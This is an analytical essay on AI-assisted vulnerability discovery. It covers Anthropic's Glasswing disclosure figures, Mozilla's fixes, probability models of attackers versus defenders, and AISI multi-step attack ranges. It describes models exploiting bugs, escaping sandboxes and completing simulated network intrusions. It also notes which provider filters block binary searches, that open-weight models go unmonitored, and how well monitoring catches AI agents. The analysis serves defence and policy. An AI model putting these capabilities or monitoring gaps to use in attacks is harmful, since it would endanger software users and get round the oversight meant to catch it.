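In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Schneier called it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the findings, and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic does publish a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry contains little more than a hash, or fingerprint, of the full description. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check it against the hash. A match proves that Anthropic hasn't changed the description since posting the hash, but not that the finding is correct.

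The security company VulnCheck has followed the ledger closely. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result a "staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the 7,349 entries:

| Status on 2 November | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
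| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total since September but only 15 fixes to the ledger. It also argued that the high share of findings Anthropic counts as valid is inconsistent with so many duplicates and withdrawals, and that the work of checking findings is shifting to the maintainers the project promised to help.

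The ledger understates the number of fixes. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patched findings, but only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. In September, Garrity (2026) found 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so the dashboard total has since risen by 208 and the ledger's by 15. One likely cause is that Anthropic names the project in a ledger entry only when the disclosure period ends, often around 45 days after a patch, and may not mark the finding as fixed until then.

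Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Most of the rise in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, therefore reflects the scanner reporting the same flaw again, as in the example codebase. VulnCheck also seems to misread this rise, taking it as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Delay does cause some collisions with other researchers. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it.

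Even under the correct definition, the duplicates are a problem, because many had already gone to maintainers by the time Anthropic noticed, and somebody may have spent time on them. Poireault reports that Anthropic said in October it had sent almost 5,000 unverified reports. The November total of 3,225 is lower mainly because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates.

Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post with an advertisement. The post's main criticism holds even with Anthropic's own figures, which show 629 patches for 5,087 reports, or only 12%.

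Claude's severity ratings are also little help to maintainers in deciding what to fix first, because most findings are rated as urgent. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Some projects have changed their procedures to cope. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since late October, so its team doesn't have to handle them confidentially.

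### Fixing your own code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had access to the same model and fixed vulnerabilities much faster. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified. Mozilla rated the severity of 180 as high, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

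Several things made this possible:

- More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others checked findings, tested patches and managed the releases. Mozilla describes long days over several months.
- Mozilla had already connected its scanner to its systems for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and releasing fixes. Engineers who received the bugs helped to tune it.
- The agents had to produce a test case that reproduced each bug, so developers could start from a demonstrated failure.
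- Mozilla doesn't usually build an exploit to find out whether a bug is dangerous. It treats certain memory errors as exploitable and uses the time to find and fix more of them.

The 271 vulnerabilities were counted at the end of the process and Anthropic's 23,019 candidates at the start, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which search worked better. Mozilla also doesn't say how many of the model's findings were still waiting for a fix.

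In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for companies, users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, an average of about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

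The number of reports per project can't fully explain why open-source fixes are slower. Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 each, while Mozilla handled hundreds in one product. But a small project may have only one or two maintainers, who also receive reports from other people with AI tools. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for serious vulnerabilities to 30 days, starting in January 2027. Some maintainers may act sooner under a shorter deadline, but it doesn't give them more working hours to write patches.

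### The figure that matters to users

Software users are safer only once the fixed version is running on their devices. The most useful throughput figures for them are the number of serious vulnerabilities removed from installed software each month and the time between discovery and installation. Findings per day measures the start of the process. Anthropic's open-source work produced about 91 candidates a day and about three patches a day.

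A patch protects users only once it is installed. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that "patched upstream", its term for a fix that the maintainers have released, doesn't mean the fix is widely installed. Cloudflare runs its software on its own servers, so its customers are protected as soon as it deploys a fix. The encryption library wolfSSL runs on billions of devices, many of which will get a fix only when their manufacturers include it in an update.

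Suppose the owner of the example codebase releases a new version every four weeks, and the average user installs it three weeks later. The developers finish two fixes at the end of each of the first three weeks. All six fixes come out in week 4 and reach the average user in week 7. If the developers worked twice as fast, the fixes would still wait for the week 4 release and reach users no sooner. If the owner released weekly instead, the fixes would reach the average user in weeks 4, 5 and 6, two weeks earlier on average, with the same model and the same developers.

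## Needing one success and needing all of them

Attackers can run the same models on the same code as defenders, but they don't have to find most of its vulnerabilities. The usual argument that this favours the attacker goes as follows:

1. An attacker needs only one usable vulnerability, meaning one that they can turn into a working exploit.
2. Failed attempts cost the attacker almost nothing, so they can keep trying.
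3. A defender has to find and remove every vulnerability, because any that remains could be the one the attacker finds.
4. The same success rate per run is therefore worth much more to an attacker than to a defender.

The arithmetic behind this is correct, but the premises hold only in some situations.

### The same passes for an attacker and a defender

Suppose again that all 20 vulnerabilities in the example codebase have a success rate of 0.3. One pass misses all of them with probability 0.7^20, or 0.08%, so an attacker who runs one pass has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. The same pass finds all 20 with probability 0.3^20, or about 3 in 100 billion.

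| Passes | At least one found | Expected coverage | All 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 30% | 3 in 100 billion |
| 2 | over 99.99% | 51% | 1 in 700,000 |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 83% | 2.5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97% | 56% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 98% |

All three columns use the same probabilities. After k passes, the chance of having found vulnerability i is q_i = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − q_i). Expected coverage is the average of the q_i, and the chance of finding every vulnerability is the product of the q_i.

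Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If the whole codebase counts as one task, pass@k measures what an attacker wants to know, because a success on any file is enough. If each vulnerability is a separate task, the average pass@k is the vulnerability coverage, which is closer to what a defender wants to know.

The costs differ just as much. An attacker who searches the files in random order and stops at the first vulnerability spends about $1,600 on average. A defender who wants a 98% chance of finding all 20 vulnerabilities has to pay $200,000 for 20 passes through the files.

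If some vulnerabilities are harder to find than others, the defender's chance of success falls sharply while the attacker's hardly changes. In the half-and-half case, one pass still finds at least one vulnerability 99.99% of the time, but no number of passes finds all 20. If the success rates follow the Beta distribution instead, the chance of finding all 20 is about 1 in 15,000 after ten passes and only 1.4% after a hundred. The limit that antirez described, where a model never finds the hardest bugs however often it runs, is mostly a problem for defenders, because an attacker can use an easy bug.

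Finding all 20 is a harsh standard, though. If the vulnerabilities are all equally hard to find, a defender who has made ten passes has a 44% chance of having missed at least one, but on average only 0.6 remain. How much the missed vulnerabilities matter depends on what an attacker could do with them.

### When one vulnerability isn't enough

If only one vulnerability in ten is usable, each of the 20 has a 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 chance per pass of giving the attacker a usable discovery. The chance of at least one such discovery in a pass is 1 − 0.97^20, or 46%.

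More passes help less than this suggests, because whether a vulnerability is usable depends on the code and the defences around it, which don't change when the agent runs again. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 vulnerabilities is usable, so the attacker's chance of success is 87% after ten passes and can never rise above 88%.

The real share of usable vulnerabilities varies widely. In Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points, Claude Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in ten of about 610 crashes, or 1.6%. In another test, Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 known memory errors in the Linux kernel. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those, or over 20% of the original 100, produced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. In the example codebase, a usable share of 1.6% would give the attacker a 9%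 chance per pass, and a share of 20% would give 71%.

The usable share also depends on where the attacker starts. Mythos Preview found many Linux vulnerabilities that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. It succeeded only with local exploits, which require the attacker to already be able to run programs on the machine.

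Even the local exploits usually needed several vulnerabilities. Linux places its code and data at random addresses each time it starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. They need another vulnerability that lets them read memory and find the right address. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples of the model combining two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities this way.

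In FreeBSD, by contrast, a flaw that Anthropic showcased gave anyone on the internet full control of a file server. The compiler's overflow protection didn't stop the attack, and FreeBSD doesn't randomise the kernel's address. The attacker needed some details about the server, including roughly when it had started, but could get them from the server without logging in. The model found the flaw and wrote the exploit within several hours, without human help.

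The Linux result is from April 2026, and models have since become better at writing exploits. The FreeBSD case shows that one vulnerability can be enough, depending on which defences the target has.

### The same two Firefox bugs

Anthropic's Firefox results support both sides of the argument. Claude Opus 4.6 turned the crashes it found in Firefox 147 into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 runs, or 72%, and gained partial control in another 29.

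Anthropic then found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. The 250 runs started from 50 different types of crash, but the model kept switching to the two best candidates. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still outperformed its predecessors. Across both versions of the test, it used four distinct bugs, or 8% of the total if each crash type came from a separate bug.

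Two reliable bugs are plenty for an attacker, and the 72% is a fair measure of how easily the model exploits them. A defender could have stopped nearly all of the 181 successful runs by fixing the right two bugs, although the model would then have tried others. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after the two best bugs were removed. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised those bugs but couldn't exploit them, and that without them it explored the others more thoroughly.

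The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, so a real attack would need at least one more step to escape it. A model of this class can do that. In one web browser, Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

Newer models show that skill at finding vulnerabilities and skill at exploiting them can develop separately. Anthropic gives these results for three models from the summer of 2026:

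| Model | Caused a crash in the OSS-Fuzz test | Full control, out of about 830 targets | Firefox exploits in 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 |

A defender can repair a flaw without exploiting it, but an attacker has to both find and exploit it. A defender who only needs crashes to investigate would therefore see no difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, while for an attacker Mythos 5.1 is about four times as good on the unguided targets.

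### Attacks with many steps

A working exploit is only part of an attack. The attacker also has to reach a machine that runs the vulnerable software, move from there to whatever they want, and finish before anyone stops them. The attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of succeeding at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

In the example codebase, suppose an attacker has a 46% chance of finding a usable vulnerability, a 70% chance of building a working exploit for it, a 50% chance of reaching the target and a 50% chance of finishing unnoticed. The attack then succeeds about 8% of the time, even though the search almost always finds some vulnerability.

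*The Last Ones*, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, tests the later stages. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 30% of attempts would require a success rate of 96.3% per step. At 99.3% per step, an agent would finish 80% of attempts. Small improvements in reliability therefore make a large difference in long attacks, and the results rose quickly:

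| Report | Model | Attempts completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | Anthropic |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | CAISI |

The May results are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic published the Opus 5 result in that model's system card. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, worked with AISI to evaluate Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

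The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network, in 3 of 10 attempts. In April, no model had completed it.

### Are attempts free?

An attacker who fails on *The Last Ones* could start again. At a success rate of 30%, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 97% of the time. At 10%, the chance is 65%, as Crosley (2026) also calculates in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*. These figures are rough because they rest on so few attempts. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and at 7%, at least one of ten attempts would succeed only about half the time.

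Cost is unlikely to stop anyone from making ten attempts. The $12,500 per attempt in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* is Breunig's estimate, not a cost that AISI reported. Crosley traced it to the budget of 100 million tokens multiplied by $125 per million, Mythos Preview's price for output tokens. The actual cost is probably lower, because agents mostly use input tokens, which cost $25 per million.

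AISI published prices for some models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models completed the range, so these are all prices of failed attacks. Mythos Preview's list prices are five times those of Opus, which suggests about $425 per attempt, or about $1,400 per completed attack at a success rate of 3 in 10. Breunig's figure would put the cost of a completed attack at almost $42,000.

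Cheap attempts make persistence more attractive. The security news site CyberScoop reports that cheaper mid-tier models can now overtake expensive ones by running for longer, whereas six months earlier they would have lost track of long tasks. Larger budgets also helped on *The Last Ones*. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study behind the two ranges, found that progress grew roughly with the logarithm of the computing power spent, without levelling off. But GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 steps on average, so extra tokens don't help every model.

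The more serious risk of a failed attempt is detection, which depends on where the attempt takes place. An attacker who has a copy of the software can search it for vulnerabilities and test exploits on their own machines without the owner knowing. They don't need the source code. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct source code from compiled programs and then search it, all offline.

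However, the company that provides the model may notice. Anthropic's filters for Opus 5 allow anyone to search source code for vulnerabilities but block searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Open-weight models have no such monitoring. AISI found that the best of them were four to seven months behind the closed models.

On a live system, every failed attempt can alert the owner. Suppose that each failure carries some chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. The chance of success within ten attempts is then:

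| Chance that a failure ends the attack | 30% success per attempt | 10% success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 65% |
| 10% | 80% | 46% |
| 50% | 46% | 18% |
| 100% | 30% | 10% |

If defenders detect every failed attempt, the attacker gets only one try, and the relevant rate is pass@1. The table still favors the attacker, because it assumes that defenders never interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded.

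Detection also reverses the asymmetry within a single attack, because the defender needs to catch only one of the attacker's steps. If each of 32 steps has a 2% chance of triggering an effective response, the attacker stays unnoticed 52% of the time. At 5% per step, this falls to 19%.

### What an undefended network leaves out

None of this affects the scores on *The Last Ones*, because nobody defends the network and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts. The agent also starts with access to the network, and the designers built a route to the goal. AISI therefore concludes only that such models can attack small, weakly defended networks they already have access to.

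Models score lower on tests that include some defence. Irregular's CyScenarioBench has simulated employees, some more careful than others, and monitoring that responds to the attacker. Opus 5 completed 33.7% of the challenges and Mythos 5 completed 47.0%. The challenges also differ from AISI's attacks in other ways, so the monitoring may not explain the lower scores. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was much weaker at evading detection than at individual attack tasks.

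There is little evidence on how well real monitoring catches AI agents. AISI let several models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. Crosley reports that one model found a five-step attack route for under £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as unusual.

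AI may help detect attacks, but it was not very good at this in early 2026. In a test by the security company Simbian, 11 models searched realistic system logs for traces of attacks (Security Today, 2026). The best, Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker behaviour, and only 25% for the stage where an attacker collects data. Simbian argues that defence is harder because an attacker has a clear goal, such as gaining full control of a machine, and so knows when they have succeeded.

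A monitor, though, can detect an attack without finding all the evidence. If an attack leaves five traces and the monitor has an independent 46% chance of catching each, it catches at least one 95% of the time. Someone then has to pick that alert out from the false ones and act on it while the attack is still going on.

Detection also protects less well against an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into. In the example above, the attacker has a 32% chance of finding a usable vulnerability and building an exploit. They do this work once, offline, and then have a separate 25% chance at each company that runs the software of getting in and finishing unnoticed. With 20 such companies, at least one attack will almost certainly succeed if the exploit works, so the overall chance of success rises from 8% to about 32%. This assumes that the companies don't warn each other.

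### Stopping an attack without finding everything

A defender can remove a whole class of vulnerability without finding its members one by one. Rewriting code in a memory-safe language, for example, prevents most memory errors. Suppose that 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities in the example codebase are memory errors and that a rewrite removes them all. The defender could also add a barrier that makes exploitation harder, so that only one vulnerability in 100 is usable instead of one in ten. The attacker's chances after one pass would then be:

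| Measure | Finds any vulnerability | Finds a usable one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 46% |
| Remove the 12 memory errors | 94% | 22% |
| Add the barrier | 99.9% | 6% |
| Both | 94% | 2% |

The barrier removes no vulnerabilities, so a benchmark for finding them would show no improvement, but it protects the software better than removing 12 of the 20 would. In practice the effects overlap, since many barriers work only against memory errors.

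Both measures have gaps. Memory-safe languages let programmers switch off the protection where they need direct access to hardware. Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in code where this protection was off, in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The flaw could crash the host machine, but the model couldn't build a working exploit to take control of it.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish barriers that block an attack from those that only make it tedious. They expect the second kind to become much weaker, because a model can work through many dull steps quickly. They count randomized memory addresses among the barriers that block an attack.

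If an attack chains several kinds of vulnerability, the defender can stop it by removing every vulnerability of one kind. Suppose that three of the 20 vulnerabilities let an attacker read memory, five let them overwrite it, and an exploit needs one of each. One pass has a 55% chance of finding at least one of each. The defender only needs to find and remove the three that allow reading, and ten passes have a 92% chance of finding all three, compared with 56% for all 20.

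Fixing one flaw in a chain stops the attack only if the attacker can't find a substitute for it. In Linux, Carlini and colleagues found a way to learn the random addresses without any memory error, because the kernel is designed to reveal one of them to ordinary programs. An attacker could still have learned the addresses even if the defender had fixed every flaw that allows memory to be read.

AISI tested some basic defences with *Doing Life*, a range similar to *The Last Ones*. Every machine runs anti-virus software, old network protocols are turned off, and machines sign their traffic so that nobody can alter it on the way. By July, the defences had prevented any complete attack, but Opus 5, which had completed *The Last Ones* in 8 of 10 attempts, got as far as step 22 of 23. Later in the year, GPT-6.2 Astra completed even the Zero Energy range every time.

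## What is left for an attacker after a defender has searched

Once a defender has found and fixed some of a program's vulnerabilities, an attacker can use only the rest. How many of the attacker's discoveries still work depends on overlap, the chance that a vulnerability found by one searcher has also been found by another. If an attacker finds ten vulnerabilities and the defender has already found and fixed nine of them, the overlap is 90% and the attacker has one left.

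The overlap between a defender's and an attacker's discoveries can be given as a share of either side's total, but security depends on the share of the attacker's vulnerabilities that the defender also knows. If the defender has found 100 vulnerabilities and the attacker has found 10, nine of which the defender also found, that share is 90%, even though the attacker knows only 9% of the defender's vulnerabilities.

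Let a_i be the chance that the attacker finds vulnerability i, and q_i the chance that the defender has found it. Then

overlap = Σ (a_i × q_i) / Σ a_i

If all vulnerabilities are equally hard for the defender to find, overlap equals the defender's vulnerability coverage. Overlap is higher than coverage if both sides find the same easy vulnerabilities, and lower if the attacker is good at finding what the defender misses.

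### Paddy and Brian

The best-known argument that overlap will be low comes from Ross Anderson. His 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* imagines a product like Windows 2000 with 1,000,000 bugs. Each has a mean time between failures of a billion hours, so a tester needs a billion hours on average to run into any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian works for the British Army and has to learn of the bugs before Paddy does. Paddy can test for 1,000 hours a year, while Brian benefits from 10,000,000 hours of testing.

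Anderson writes that after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, but that Brian has only a 10% chance of having found Paddy's bug. The figure for Paddy is right, since 1,000,000 bugs × 1,000 hours / 1,000,000,000 hours gives 1. The same calculation for Brian gives 10,000 bugs, not 100,000, which is 1% of the total, so his chance of having found Paddy's bug is only 1%.

The slip makes the argument look weaker than it is. Anderson also says that Brian will find the bug after ten years, by which time Paddy will have found nine more. With the stated inputs, Brian has less than a 10% chance of finding it in ten years of testing. He would need 693 million hours of testing, or about 69 years at his pace, for an even chance.

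The inputs and results agree in a later version of the example, from the textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020). This version replaces Paddy with Ahmed, who has 10,000 hours of testing a year, and gives Brian 100,000,000 hours. Ahmed then finds 10 bugs and Brian finds about 100,000. Brian has roughly a 10% chance of knowing any given one of Ahmed's bugs, and about a 1 in 10 billion chance of knowing all ten.

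Anderson considers three possibilities that might help the defender. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy, the attacker, would then need about 100 helpers to find one, but the chance that Brian, the defender, had already found it would stay the same. Second, a single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a large group of bugs at once. Third, the developers could make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs, which Anderson thought commercially unlikely.

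### If some bugs are easier to find

The example depends heavily on the assumption that every bug is equally hard to find. In the first year, Brian does ten thousand times as much testing as Paddy but removes only 1% of the bugs, so the time Paddy needs to find the next one rises only from 1,000 hours to 1,010.

Anderson's later work gives a different picture. In real software, testers find the easy bugs first, and those are also the ones an attacker would probably have found first. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, uses a result from the study of software reliability. After t hours of testing and fixing, the rate at which a large system fails is roughly

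K / t

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. The next failure therefore takes about t/K hours, and ten times as much testing by the defender makes the attacker's next discovery take ten times as long. The pattern first appeared in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. It also matches the law that Böhme and Falk found for fuzzing, because a total that grows with the logarithm of effort grows at a rate of one over effort.

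Safety engineers have a rule of thumb that a system should be tested for at least as long as it is meant to run between failures, which means that K in the formula is at least 1. At K = 1, the best case for the defender, Paddy would need about 10 million hours to find a bug after Brian's first year. For Paddy to need only 1,000 hours, K would have to be 10,000. The attacker's advantage in the original story therefore depends on how difficulty is spread across the bugs, as well as on needing only one bug.

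In the long run, K/t is less favourable to defenders than a model in which all bugs are equally hard to find. In that model, enough testing eventually removes nearly all the bugs, and the failure rate falls exponentially. Under K/t, harder bugs always remain, so the failure rate falls more slowly.

It also assumes that bugs are independent, that testers find them at random and that developers fix them immediately. An attacker may search differently from the testers. Anderson's textbook chapter compares testing to natural selection. Snakes that prey on rabbits select for alertness but not speed, so the rabbits' survival so far is a poor guide to how they will do against foxes. Similarly, years of fuzzing make a program hard to break by fuzzing but may leave many flaws that an AI agent could find by reading the code.

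Anderson used the formula to compare open and closed software. Publishing the source code makes bugs easier to find, but under these assumptions it helps attackers and defenders equally. The same algebra applies to a new AI model that makes everyone's search ten times faster. On the day the model is released, the attacker finds bugs ten times as fast. To bring that rate back to its old level, the defender has to search with the new model for 90% as many hours as all the earlier testing took. A defender who can run thousands of agents at once could do this quickly, provided developers can fix what the agents find.

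### The example codebase after five passes

Suppose the owner of the example codebase has run five passes, at a cost of $50,000, and fixed every vulnerability they found. An attacker then runs one pass over the repaired code. The table compares an attacker who uses the same model as the owner with one who uses a different model that finds each remaining vulnerability with probability 0.3. The columns are the three cases used since the section on repeated runs.

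| | All at 0.3 | Half at 0.6, half at 0 | Beta(0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities left | 3.4 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| Overlap, same model | 83% | 99% | 92% |
| Attacker finds at least one, same model | 64% | 6% | 38% |
| Overlap, different model | 83% | 49% | 53% |
| Attacker finds at least one, different model | 64% | 97% | 95% |

Before the owner searched, one pass would have found a vulnerability at least 99.9% of the time in the first two cases. If all vulnerabilities are equally hard to find, five passes by the owner reduce this chance to 64%, which is still high for an attacker who spends a fifth as much as the owner did.

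In the half-and-half case, the codebase has three times as many vulnerabilities left, yet an attacker with the same model has only a 6% chance of finding one. More passes would hardly help, because there is only about a 10% chance that any vulnerability the model can find remains. Against the same code, an attacker whose model has a 30% chance of finding each of the ten hidden vulnerabilities succeeds 97% of the time.

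These are the chances of finding any vulnerability, usable or not. If only one in ten is usable, as in the previous section, the chance of finding a usable one is about 10% in the first case. In the half-and-half case, it is 0.6% with the same model and 26% with a different model.

### Shared blind spots

A blind spot is a set of vulnerabilities that a searcher cannot find, or finds so rarely that more runs are pointless. When the attacker and defender share a blind spot, the vulnerabilities in it do no harm for now. The defender gets this protection without fixing anything, but can't tell how much of it they have.

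The protection also ends suddenly. A new model can expose the same vulnerabilities in every program that people searched with the old one, and both sides then race to find them. This is when defenders benefit most from early access and from the delay before freely downloadable models catch up, which AISI put at four to seven months.

A defender can prepare by using more than one model. In the half-and-half case, five more passes with the old model leave the other attacker's chance at 97%, while five passes with that attacker's model, followed by fixes, reduce it to 40%. Both sets of passes cost the same if the two models cost the same per run.

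Attackers gain by searching differently from defenders. Timothée Chauvin, a co-author of Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview, notes that they already concentrate on code that defenders' fuzzers don't reach, which public reports identify for many open-source projects. But he expects an attacker and a defender who use the same AI model on the same code to find much the same vulnerabilities, which helps the defender.

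AI systems seem to share some blind spots, but not all. All ten small models in AISLE's benchmark missed the same 11 vulnerabilities. AISLE's own system had found these, so a different scaffold or a stronger model was enough to find them.

### Sparse and dense search

Chauvin uses overlap to argue that AI will eventually favour defenders. Searching for vulnerabilities used to require so much skilled labour that each side examined only a small part of the world's software, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. Two sparse, independent searches rarely find the same vulnerability, so the attacker keeps nearly everything it finds, as Paddy does. Fuzzing changed this less than it might have, because people have to set it up for each program and it reaches little of the code in many important projects.

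AI agents need much less preparation, so defenders can search far more code more thoroughly. They then find a large share of all the vulnerabilities, including most of those that attackers find. If defenders found and fixed every vulnerability, attackers would have none left.

Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools such as fuzzers, found 70 to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the codebases it reviewed. If so, and if most of those were Mythos Preview's own discoveries, no later model can find as many old vulnerabilities in that code. Chauvin gives several reasons:

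- Nobody had searched most of these codebases for vulnerabilities before, so the model found many easy ones.
- A vulnerability is often simple to recognise for someone who is reading the right code and looking for it, even when the exploit is hard to write.
- Severe vulnerabilities tend to be superficial. The exceptions are mostly use-after-free bugs, flaws that depend on the exact timing of events, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

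Chauvin calls this estimate a best guess, and other evidence makes it look optimistic. Together, the five AI configurations in the wolfSSL test found only 67% of the listed vulnerabilities, and the list leaves out any that are still undiscovered. The curl project confirmed dozens of vulnerabilities in a year when several AI tools, including Mythos Preview, had already searched its code. But these counts include many minor flaws, while Chauvin's estimate covers only severe ones.

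Even if a defender found 75% of the vulnerabilities in a single codebase, an attacker would still have a good chance of finding one. In the example, five of the 20 vulnerabilities would remain, and a model that found each with probability 0.3 would find at least one 83% of the time. If one in ten were usable, the chance of finding a usable one would be 14%. The estimate also counts vulnerabilities as found whether or not they have been patched, and by November 2026 maintainers had patched only 12% of those that Anthropic had reported to them.

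### When more searching helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, put the move from sparse to dense search into a formula. A program contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. The expected number that only the attacker knows is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The formula multiplies the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds by the share the defender has missed. It assumes that the two searches are independent, that nobody adds new vulnerabilities, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no vulnerabilities are left.

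If both sides find x vulnerabilities, S is x(N − x)/N. With N = 20, S is 1.8 when each side finds 2, rises to 5 when each finds 10, and falls back to 1.8 when each finds 18. Finding more helps the attacker at first, because it finds more of what the defender missed, but once each side finds more than half of the vulnerabilities, further searching helps the defender, because it has missed so few. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a large enough defending army can cover the whole front.

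Later passes over the example codebase find fewer new vulnerabilities, but the pattern still holds if the defender can find every vulnerability. The next table gives the average number of vulnerabilities that only the attacker knows about when both sides run the same number of passes.

| Passes by each side | Both find all 20 at 0.3 | Both find 10 at 0.6 and miss the other 10 | Defender misses 10, attacker finds all 20 at 0.3 |
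|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 9.7 |

In the last column, the defender never reaches the phase that favours it. Garfinkel and Dafoe list the defender's ability to cover every point of attack among the conditions that are sufficient for their result, and a defender whose model can't find some vulnerabilities doesn't meet that condition. The dispute over whether more tokens keep finding bugs therefore matters to their analysis. A defender who spends enough will reach the favourable phase if every vulnerability has some chance of being found, but needs a better or different model if some have none.

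Garfinkel and Dafoe raised the possibility that automated tools find more similar sets of vulnerabilities than people do, which would favour defenders. They considered the short-term effect of automation unclear, but thought defence would clearly win in the long run if tools let defenders find a large majority of vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear.

The order of the searches matters as well as their size. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch's *The Mathematics of Obscurity* first models a contest in which the attackers need one error and the defenders need all of them. If there are 20 errors and each person has a 1% chance of finding each one, 7 attackers have a 75% chance of success, while the defenders need 424 people for the same chance. But defenders don't have to find every error, only to find each one before the attackers do, so the paper's second model is a race for a single error,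 in which a tie counts as a win for the attackers.

Suppose both sides search the example codebase pass by pass, every vulnerability has a success rate of 0.3, and a fix takes no time. The attacker has a 59% chance of getting to each vulnerability first, which comes to about 12 of the 20. If the defender completes five passes before the attacker starts, the attacker gets to only about two first. A defender can gain this kind of lead by searching before release.

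Lohn and Jackson are less hopeful than Garfinkel and Dafoe. In their model, described in the section on repeated runs, a creative searcher keeps finding vulnerabilities for years without exhausting them. They conclude that advances in discovery could help attackers more than defenders, because there would be more vulnerabilities to manage and to exploit. They prefer a fast search to a creative one for a defender who wants to remove as many vulnerabilities as possible before release.

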